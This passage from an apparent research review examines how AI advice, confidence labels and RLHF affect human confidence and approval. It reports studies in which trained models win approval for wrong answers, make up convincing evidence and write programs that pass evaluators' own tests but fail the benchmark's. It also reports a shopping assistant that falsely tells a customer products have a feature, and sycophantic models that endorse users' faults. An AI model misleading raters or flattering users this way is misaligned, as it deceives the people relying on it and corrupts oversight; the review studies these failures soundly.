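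Added details do not always make people more confident. Tversky describes an experiment in which people became less sure that a man was a child abuser after learning an irrelevant fact, that he managed a hardware store. To raise confidence, a detail probably has to seem to fit the conclusion, like the claim that a Fiat suited Monica's practical nature. The theory also predicts underconfidence when good evidence looks dull. An AI that correctly reports a small but consistent advantage across thousands of trials may leave people less sure than they should be.

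### How much of it is an artefact

Some psychologists think that much of this overconfidence is an artefact of how researchers choose questions or analyse answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting attributed it to the choice of questions in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991). Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a team in the top football league. This usually works, and a person who has learned how often it works will be well calibrated on ordinary pairs of cities. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so their questions include too many cases where such clues fail. Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves warned about this, giving the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

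When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people about randomly chosen German cities, they were 70.8% confident on average and right 71.7% of the time. On ordinary general knowledge questions, the same people were 66.7% confident and right only 52.9% of the time. This difference is a serious problem for the older experiments, but the city questions were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict less overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states and still found overconfidence. People were about 75% confident and 68% right about which state had more people, and about 66% confident and 50% right about which had the higher rate of high-school graduation. The lawyers' cases are also hard to dismiss as a product of question selection, because no researcher picked them to be misleading.

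A second criticism concerns random error. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) that people whose underlying judgements are perfectly calibrated can look overconfident if they turn those judgements into numbers inconsistently. Suppose an evaluator judges 200 answers. She correctly believes that 100 of them each have a 60% chance of being right and the other 100 each have an 80% chance. She reports the chance she believes half the time, a number 20 points too high a quarter of the time, and a number 20 points too low a quarter of the time.

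| Reported confidence | Number of answers | Share right | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 80% | 20 points |
| 80% | 75 | 73.3% | 6.7 points |
| 60% | 75 | 66.7% | −6.7 points |
| 40% | 25 | 60% | −20 points |

Her reports of 100% all come from answers that she really thought had an 80% chance of being right, so a researcher who examined only those answers would think she was badly overconfident. Her expected calibration error is 0.10, even though her underlying judgements are perfect. But her average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so her signed overconfidence is zero. Random error of this kind affects the average only if the scale cuts some of it off. If the scale started at 50%, her 25 reports of 40% would have to become 50%, and she would appear 1.25 points overconfident.

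Juslin, Winman and Olsson applied similar reasoning to the hard-easy effect in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000). Someone who is always 70% confident, and has a 70% chance of being right, will sometimes get five out of ten questions right and sometimes nine. If researchers use these scores to label the first quiz hard and the second easy, she will look 20 points overconfident on the hard quiz and 20 points underconfident on the easy one. The ends of the scale add to the effect, because a person who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and a person guessing between two options can't be underconfident if the scale starts at 50%. After allowing for these problems, Juslin and colleagues found little hard-easy effect in studies that used representative samples of questions.

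These criticisms don't fully explain overconfidence. Harvey (1997) notes that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something different from what psychologists originally set out to explain. Psychologists were largely trying to explain why average confidence exceeds average accuracy, and errors that cancel out can't produce that gap. Moore and Healy also chose their easy and hard quizzes in advance, so luck in the scores didn't determine which quizzes counted as hard. Their theory still implies that some overestimation on hard questions is a reasonable response to not knowing how hard they are.

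Even a perfectly rational person can be badly calibrated on a particular set of questions. Kadane and Lichtenstein proved in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that a person with consistent beliefs who gets no feedback should expect to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that an AI is right about everything in some field, and a 20% chance that it is wrong about everything. You should be 80% confident in each of its answers, but you will be either 20 points underconfident or 80 points overconfident. An AI that repeats one mistake across many answers creates a milder version of this problem.

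### What a fair baseline requires

People can be overconfident for all these reasons without an AI, so only an increase over that baseline can count as harm from the AI. Researchers have to measure the baseline because they can't safely guess it. In the film experiment, people without the AI were barely overconfident, even though they got most questions wrong, while people judging children's drawings were overconfident by 15 points.

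The questions also have to be equally difficult with and without the AI. Suppose people without an AI answer easy questions with 80% confidence and 85% accuracy, while people with an AI answer hard questions with 70% confidence and 55% accuracy. The first group is underconfident by 5 points and the second is overconfident by 15, but the hard-easy effect might account for the whole 20-point difference. The simplest solution is to draw questions at random from those that people actually ask, and then assign the same questions at random to be answered with or without the AI.

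The AI can make the questions easier or harder in practice by giving people right or wrong answers, so it helps to split the change in overconfidence into the change in confidence and the change in accuracy. In the film experiment, about 46 of the 64 points of added overconfidence came from higher confidence and 18 from lower accuracy.

Giving both groups the same questions removes most of the effect of misleading items. Random error cancels only if it affects both groups equally, which is less likely when the AI pushes people towards the top of the scale. Someone who is 98% sure can understate their confidence by 20 points but overstate it by only 2, so the ratings may underestimate how confident the AI has made people.

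## Taking advice and relying on machines

How much an AI changes people's confidence depends partly on how they treat advice. Psychologists have studied this mostly with advice from other people, and aviation researchers with automated warnings. Both usually measure reliance, which means following advice when making a decision, however confident one is. Their experiments show when people accept bad advice and when they ignore good advice, but someone can do either without being falsely confident.

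### The judge-advisor experiment

Most experiments on advice have three steps. A person, whom researchers call the judge, makes an estimate. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate, and finally gives a second estimate of her own, which may be the same as the first. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a judge who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and learns that "advisor K" said 1830. Researchers calculate how far the judge moves towards the advice:

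Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is −20 / −75 = 0.27. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

This judge should have moved further toward the advice. The canal opened in 1869, so her first estimate was 36 years too late and the advice was 39 years too early. The midpoint, 1867.5, is less than two years out. Two people's errors fall on opposite sides of the truth often enough that averaging two independent estimates usually helps.

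However, judges rarely move halfway toward the advice. In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students answered 15 questions about historical dates, with advice drawn at random from other students' answers. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, even though the advisors were slightly more accurate than the judges. Yaniv calculated from the correct dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it the extra weight would have improved their accuracy by only a few per cent more.

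Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. They also found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Later experiments mostly found the same discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering about 17,000 people. On average, judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

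In Yaniv's view, people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. This fits his finding that students who knew more about the dates gave the advice less weight (0.20, versus 0.33 for the others). If he is right, people may discount a chatbot's advice less, because a chatbot gives reasons with its answer, often to someone who hasn't yet thought of any. His experiments can't confirm this, since the advisors supplied only a date.

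Discounting advice may also be more sensible than it looks. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, notes that outside these experiments, trusting others too much can be very harmful. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice by adding years to the judge's own estimate or subtracting years from it, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The more knowledgeable students gave the misleading advice an average weight of about 0.23, not much less than the 0.31 they gave the helpful advice. People who can't easily tell good advice from bad limit the harm by moving only slightly towards either.

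### The advisor's confidence as a cue

Someone who can't check advice can still notice how sure the advisor sounds. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and in the third they also tended to think that this advisor had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

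It is often reasonable to assume that a confident advisor is accurate. Sniezek and Van Swol found in 2001 that confident advisors were more persuasive, but Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the more confident advisors in that experiment also tended to be more accurate. The advisors earned more when the judges were right, so they had a reason to report their confidence honestly. *Trust is a two-way street*, a later article on advice, reports that Sniezek and Van Swol also found that judges who trusted their advisor were more likely to take the advice and were more confident afterwards. Trust can therefore increase both reliance and confidence, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

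Sah and colleagues invented advisors so that they could vary confidence and accuracy independently. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from an advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisors were about 95% sure of each answer and others about 30% sure. In each group, some were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs and gave low credibility ratings to advisors who had been confident and wrong.

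The result changed in a second experiment, where participants either could not find out how accurate the advisor was or had to pay to do so. Confident advisors were persuasive whether or not they were right, and participants were less interested in buying an advisor's record when the advisor sounded sure. Many people who ask an AI a question are in a similar position. A confident tone could therefore make a wrong answer more believable and make people less likely to check it.

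### Advice from algorithms

Psychologists disagree about whether people prefer advice from a person or from an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human. They seemed to forgive human errors more readily than the model's.

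Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Most people gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

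These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly hadn't seen how accurate the algorithm was. Sah and colleagues' human advisors also lost influence when people could see their errors. Someone who asks a chatbot questions whose answers they can't check is closer to Logg and colleagues' participants, and will probably keep trusting it until they notice a mistake.

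### Automation bias

Automated warnings can lead people to neglect better evidence they can see. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. There were 100 such events in total.

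Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid then failed in two ways. On six events it gave no warning, and on six others it recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted. Each kind of failure can cause a different kind of human error:

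- An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without it missed only 3% of the same events.
- A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid was still useful. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

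Omission errors are easy to overlook in research on chatbots, because most experiments test whether people accept a wrong answer. But a person who asks an AI to check a contract may miss a bad clause because the AI didn't mention it. She never sees a false statement, so researchers can't measure her confidence by asking whether she believes what the AI wrote. They would have to ask how sure she is that the contract has no other problems.

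Skitka also tested some obvious remedies in a second experiment. Adding another crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling people they must verify the aid's recommendations or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't help them notice events the aid had missed.

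In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention, because people with several things to do spend less time looking at information that a machine is already monitoring.

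This seems to contradict the research on discounting, in which people used advice too little. One likely reason is that Yaniv's judges had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas Skitka's students often had no opinion until they saw the aid's answer. The students were also busy with a joystick, so checking was extra work. People who ask a chatbot before thinking about a question are much like those students, so the research on discounting may understate how readily they accept its answer.

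### Why reliance is not false confidence

People can follow bad advice without believing it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, but indicated in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

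Skitka's students also relied on a machine whose accuracy they underestimated. They thought its recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the machine had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow its wrong recommendations more often. This doesn't prove that they doubted any particular recommendation, because Skitka did not ask how confident they were when they pressed the button.

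*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine without checking easily available evidence against it. In the strong form, they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. Someone with the weak form may sincerely believe the machine, while someone with the strong form may have serious doubts. A researcher who records only what people do will count both as automation bias.

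Suppose an AI gets 60 out of 100 difficult questions right, and four evaluators would each get 40 right without it. Two of them always follow the AI and two always ignore it.

| | Confidence matches accuracy | Confidence exceeds accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the AI (60 right)** | Rightly unsure: 60% confident in each answer | Wrongly sure: 90% confident in each answer |
| **Ignores the AI (40 right)** | Rightly unsure: 40% confident in each answer | Wrongly sure: 85% confident in each answer |

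A measure of reliance gives both evaluators in the top row the same score, although one is perfectly calibrated and the other is 30 points overconfident. The calibrated one accepts 40 wrong answers with good reason, because she would get even more wrong on her own. If a developer made her so suspicious of the AI that she ignored it and trusted her own judgement, she could end up in the bottom right cell. Her reliance on wrong answers would fall to zero, but her accuracy would drop by 20 points and her overconfidence would rise to 45.

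Measuring false confidence alone has the opposite problem. It shows that both evaluators in the right-hand column are too sure of themselves, but not that one should be more sceptical of the AI and the other should listen to it more. Without a baseline, it also can't show whether the AI caused the overconfidence.

The weight-of-advice formula also can't measure the effect of advice that matches the judge's first estimate, which matters for sycophantic AIs. Suppose the judge who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 asks a chatbot, and it agrees with her. The advice equals her first estimate, so the formula divides by zero and researchers have to leave her answer out. But agreement is a natural reason to become more confident. She might go from 50% to 90% sure of a date that is 36 years off without changing her answer. Measures that count how often people switch to the AI's answer would miss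 this too.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and defined automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. By that definition, researchers can find automation bias without measuring anyone's confidence. Studies of automation bias are good evidence that people act on wrong advice, but they support the claim that AI outputs worsen calibration only if the researchers also measured confidence.

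### Showing people the AI's confidence

Developers could try to improve both reliance and calibration by showing how sure the AI is of each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles, compared with the 26% that people got right alone in a pilot study.

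On eight puzzles the confidence label suited the answer, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven the label was misleading, because the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium labels. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was suitable, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

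Misleading confidence labels made people more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one when the AI expressed high confidence, and much more likely to reject a correct answer when it expressed low confidence. Among people who started with a wrong answer, Fregosi and colleagues found that the ratio of the odds of rejecting the AI's correct answer to the odds of accepting it was 0.54 with suitable labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

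These results show that people follow confidence labels, but not that they can tell whether the labels are any good. All the participants saw suitable and misleading labels mixed together. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, only eight had a suitable one, which is barely better than chance, yet the labels still had a large effect on their behavior. The researchers also made sure the AI gave no wrong answers or misleading labels on the first three puzzles, which may have encouraged people to trust it. And because the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, some of the difference in accuracy could come from the puzzles themselves.

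What Fregosi and colleagues call calibration is also closer to discrimination. The suitable labels were useful because they separated right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment is less informative about people's own calibration. Before and after seeing the AI's answer, participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "totally confident". Researchers can't compare these ratings directly with the share of answers that were right. Fregosi and colleagues used the ratings in their measure of appropriate reliance, but only for puzzles where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In those cases, reliance counted as appropriate when people became surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. The measure doesn't record whether someone who switched to a wrong answer was sure of it or guessing.

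Accurate labels may not be the best way to improve people's decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes make its users more accurate as well as more confident. This makes sense if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But in the white blood cell experiment, understated probabilities improved people's calibration. A developer who wants people to use good advice might therefore overstate the AI's confidence, while one who wants people to know how often they are right might understate it.

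Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment also rated the usefulness of the AI's advice from 1 to 4. Suitable labels raised the average only from 2.09 to 2.21, while advice labeled high-confidence averaged 2.48 and advice labeled low-confidence averaged 1.87. A developer who relied on these ratings would have more reason to make the AI sound confident than to make its confidence informative.

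## Human approval as the rival measure

Usefulness ratings like these are a form of approval. If approval rose only when outputs became more correct, developers would have little reason to measure people's confidence too. Wen and colleagues tested whether approval can rise even when correctness does not, by asking people to judge the outputs of two small models before and after RLHF.

### Approval before and after training

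In the first task, a model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right.

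In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve competition-style problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on test cases they wrote. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

Both models dated from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's ratings of arguments about these passages, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Whether a program passed those tests predicted the evaluators' judgements almost as well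 as the evaluators predicted each other's.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's errors were not simply on harder problems. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount while correctness stayed nearly flat, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On questions with the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance.

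The evaluators did worse with the trained model despite trying about as hard. They used the full three minutes on questions with both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but its wrong programs often passed those tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. On questions, the trained model contradicted itself less and made up evidence that was more convincing.

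Evaluators rated their confidence in each output as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. After the model's training, evaluators were 100% confident in more of the wrong answers to questions. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the student evaluators knew how easy it is to miss a bug. These figures are not true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%". They still distinguish evaluators who leaned towards a wrong answer from those who were certain of it, whereas an approval rate counts both the same.

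Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correctness. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this training had not rewarded the models for arguing well, so their arguments were weak and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at approval could have missed the gain in accuracy.

### A flaw in the question-answering experiment

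Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and wouldn't have received a higher reward for giving it, so it had little to learn except how to sound persuasive. When the critics repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

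They then gave the full passages to both a newer model and the general reward model, and had the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Training on human preferences can evidently make a model much more accurate if the model and whatever rewards it both have the evidence.

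*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power. They also argued that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained wasn't given the passage either. The original paper also didn't mention the cuts.

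Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the newer model would also have won approval for more wrong answers. They retrained a model for only one of the three cases in the table. The programming result looks more reliable. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but the critics doubt that this accounts for most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but object that the experiment can't show how strong this incentive is in ordinary training.

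Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar gap when the model had all the facts. They trained a shopping assistant that could see each product's features and prices, while the customer could learn the features only by asking. They scored the outcome for the customer as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. When the assistant trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the average score fell below that of buying nothing. In one example, the assistant said two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

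In this experiment a larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings used for training. The result shows that a model can learn to exploit a rater who can't check its claims, but real shoppers might be harder to fool. Together with the programming result, it is still good evidence that approval can rise when correctness doesn't. How often this happens in the training of current commercial models is much less certain.

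### Why agreement earns approval

Raters may also approve of an answer because it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters behaved badly, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

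The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. People whose actions were endorsed rated themselves more "in the right", by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the quality of the replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the AI more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

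Approval and conviction therefore rose together, the pattern that worries supporters of the proposal. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict serves as a rough known answer, and endorsement moved people away from it. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some people who felt more in the right may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference probably comes from criticism making people less confident. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that the conversations were brief and quotes a researcher who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse as conversations go on.

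Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one assistant, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Their accuracy differed greatly when a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer, but hardly at all on ordinary test questions.

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
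| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns, which come from separate tasks, show how much higher people rated each version on five-point scales. People rated the last three versions almost the same, although those versions' accuracy under pressure ranged from 60% to 9%.

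People might have thought less of the accuracy-first version because of its tone, since Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately. Cheng and colleagues did so in one experiment and found that whether a reply took people's side affected how good they thought it was, while whether it was warm or machine-like made no significant difference. This suggests that agreement itself affects ratings, at least when the subject is the rater's own behaviour.

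Other results from Naveed and Fain are less worrying, because they show no measurable harm from the versions of the assistant that people liked better. The 200 people who discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Another 198 people used the assistant's feedback to revise two emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions either.

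These tasks were not well suited to revealing false confidence, however. Policy questions have no known answers, and the emails were easy enough that bad feedback might not have mattered. The one hint of an effect on confidence was that people became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions. But the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions, and the overall test for drops in confidence fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

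### How training magnifies a small bias

A slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. Raters compare pairs of answers, and prefer the agreeing one in a share p of comparisons. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers are equally attractive to raters and so are all corrections, their analysis implies that

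New odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (p / (1 − p))^β

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose β is 5 and the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training (odds of 0.25).

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 8% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 20% of the time |
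| 55% of the time | 41% of the time |
| 60% of the time | 65% of the time |

Raters who favour agreement only 60% of the time can more than triple the model's rate of agreeing. Training shifts the model towards whichever answer raters tend to prefer, and further with more training pressure, rather than matching how often they prefer it. This is how training comes to optimise for an evaluator's error. The same process reduces sycophancy if raters lean even slightly towards corrections. Training can't strengthen agreement with a particular false belief if the model never agrees with it.

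Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake or answers that correct it. They took questions on which a simulated user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and for each generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on these questions and fell on the others. Approval, as these reward models represent it, therefore favoured the truth on most questions but not on a large minority.

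Raters might favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second problem should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, though they did not test this. Chatbot companies collect many of their ratings this way.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a trial before the release, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI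 launched it because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update within days.

This is the clearest commercial example of approval misleading a developer, though OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. It did not report whether users had become surer of false beliefs. Its pre-release checks also did not include a test for sycophancy. A simple measure of how often the model agreed with users' mistakes might have caught the problem without measuring confidence.

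### The case for approval

Human approval can reveal failures that an answer key or a measure of calibration would miss. An email to a landlord can be accurate but far too rude to send, and the sender is usually the best judge of that. An answer can also be correct but too technical, too long or beside the point. OpenAI still considers its thumbs-down data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

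This defence works for qualities that people can see in the output, such as tone and clarity. It works less well for usefulness, because people often find out only later whether advice was useful. The shopping assistant's customers were satisfied when the conversation ended, before they had found out what they had bought. When Liang and colleagues showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, satisfaction and true usefulness rose together. In a study with human participants, assistants trained this way also left people more satisfied and better served. Developers may therefore be able to fix part of the problem by asking for approval later.

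Developers can also use approval on questions with no known answer, which include most of what people ask chatbots, such as who was at fault in an argument with a friend. A measure of calibration can't replace it there. But developers can find out how trustworthy approval is by testing it on questions with known answers. If people approve more wrong outputs after each round of training, as the evaluators in the programming task did, approval is probably becoming less reliable on other questions too. This is only a rough guide, since questions with known answers may be easier to check than the rest.

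The third argument is that approval becomes more accurate when raters have more expertise and time. This is almost true by definition in the question-answering task, because the known answers were chosen by three to five people who had no time limit. The gap between approval and correctness in that task is therefore the difference between the judgments of hurried individuals and those of an unhurried group. The OpenAI case gives some evidence that expertise helps, since a few expert testers sensed a problem that ordinary users' ratings did not reveal.

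But good raters may not be enough if the reward model isn't given the text they read. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the task-specific reward model was trained to imitate ratings from people who had no time limit. Evaluators' approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points, about as much as with the general reward model. This may well be because the reward model didn't have the passages. Without them, it couldn't check arguments against the text and could learn only which arguments careful people tend to believe.

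Cost is the other obstacle. Wen and colleagues describe judgements by groups of experts with no time limit as too expensive for large-scale training, which is why developers use hurried raters and reward models. Developers may be able to reduce the cost by giving raters better tools, or by having two AIs argue opposite sides.

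## Model accuracy as the rival measure

Developers can measure a model's accuracy without raters by comparing its answers with known answers. Flattery and persuasive writing can't distort the result, because nobody has to judge the output. Accuracy might be enough to measure harm if people always believed an AI's answers as much as its accuracy justified. But people also respond to an answer's wording and to the AI's choice of facts, and both can change while accuracy stays the same.

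### Model confidence and human confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can read off the probability it gives each option in a multiple-choice question. Steyvers and colleagues treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They compared it with human confidence, which they measured by asking people to read the model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. These people did not see the model's probability.

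The researchers chose 350 exam-style questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for a small version of GPT-4o. About 40 people judged each model's ordinary explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

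Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the calibration gap, and the difference between the last two the discrimination gap. People were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities were much better at this, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not pass on.

Some of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right but only 63% of the chosen ones, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked 22 points overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, which got about half the questions right in both sets.

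The calibration gap was smallest for GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, but its discrimination gap was the largest. It was also tested on a different kind of question, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are easier to judge. Because all three models are old, the exact sizes of these gaps are probably a poor guide to current chatbots.

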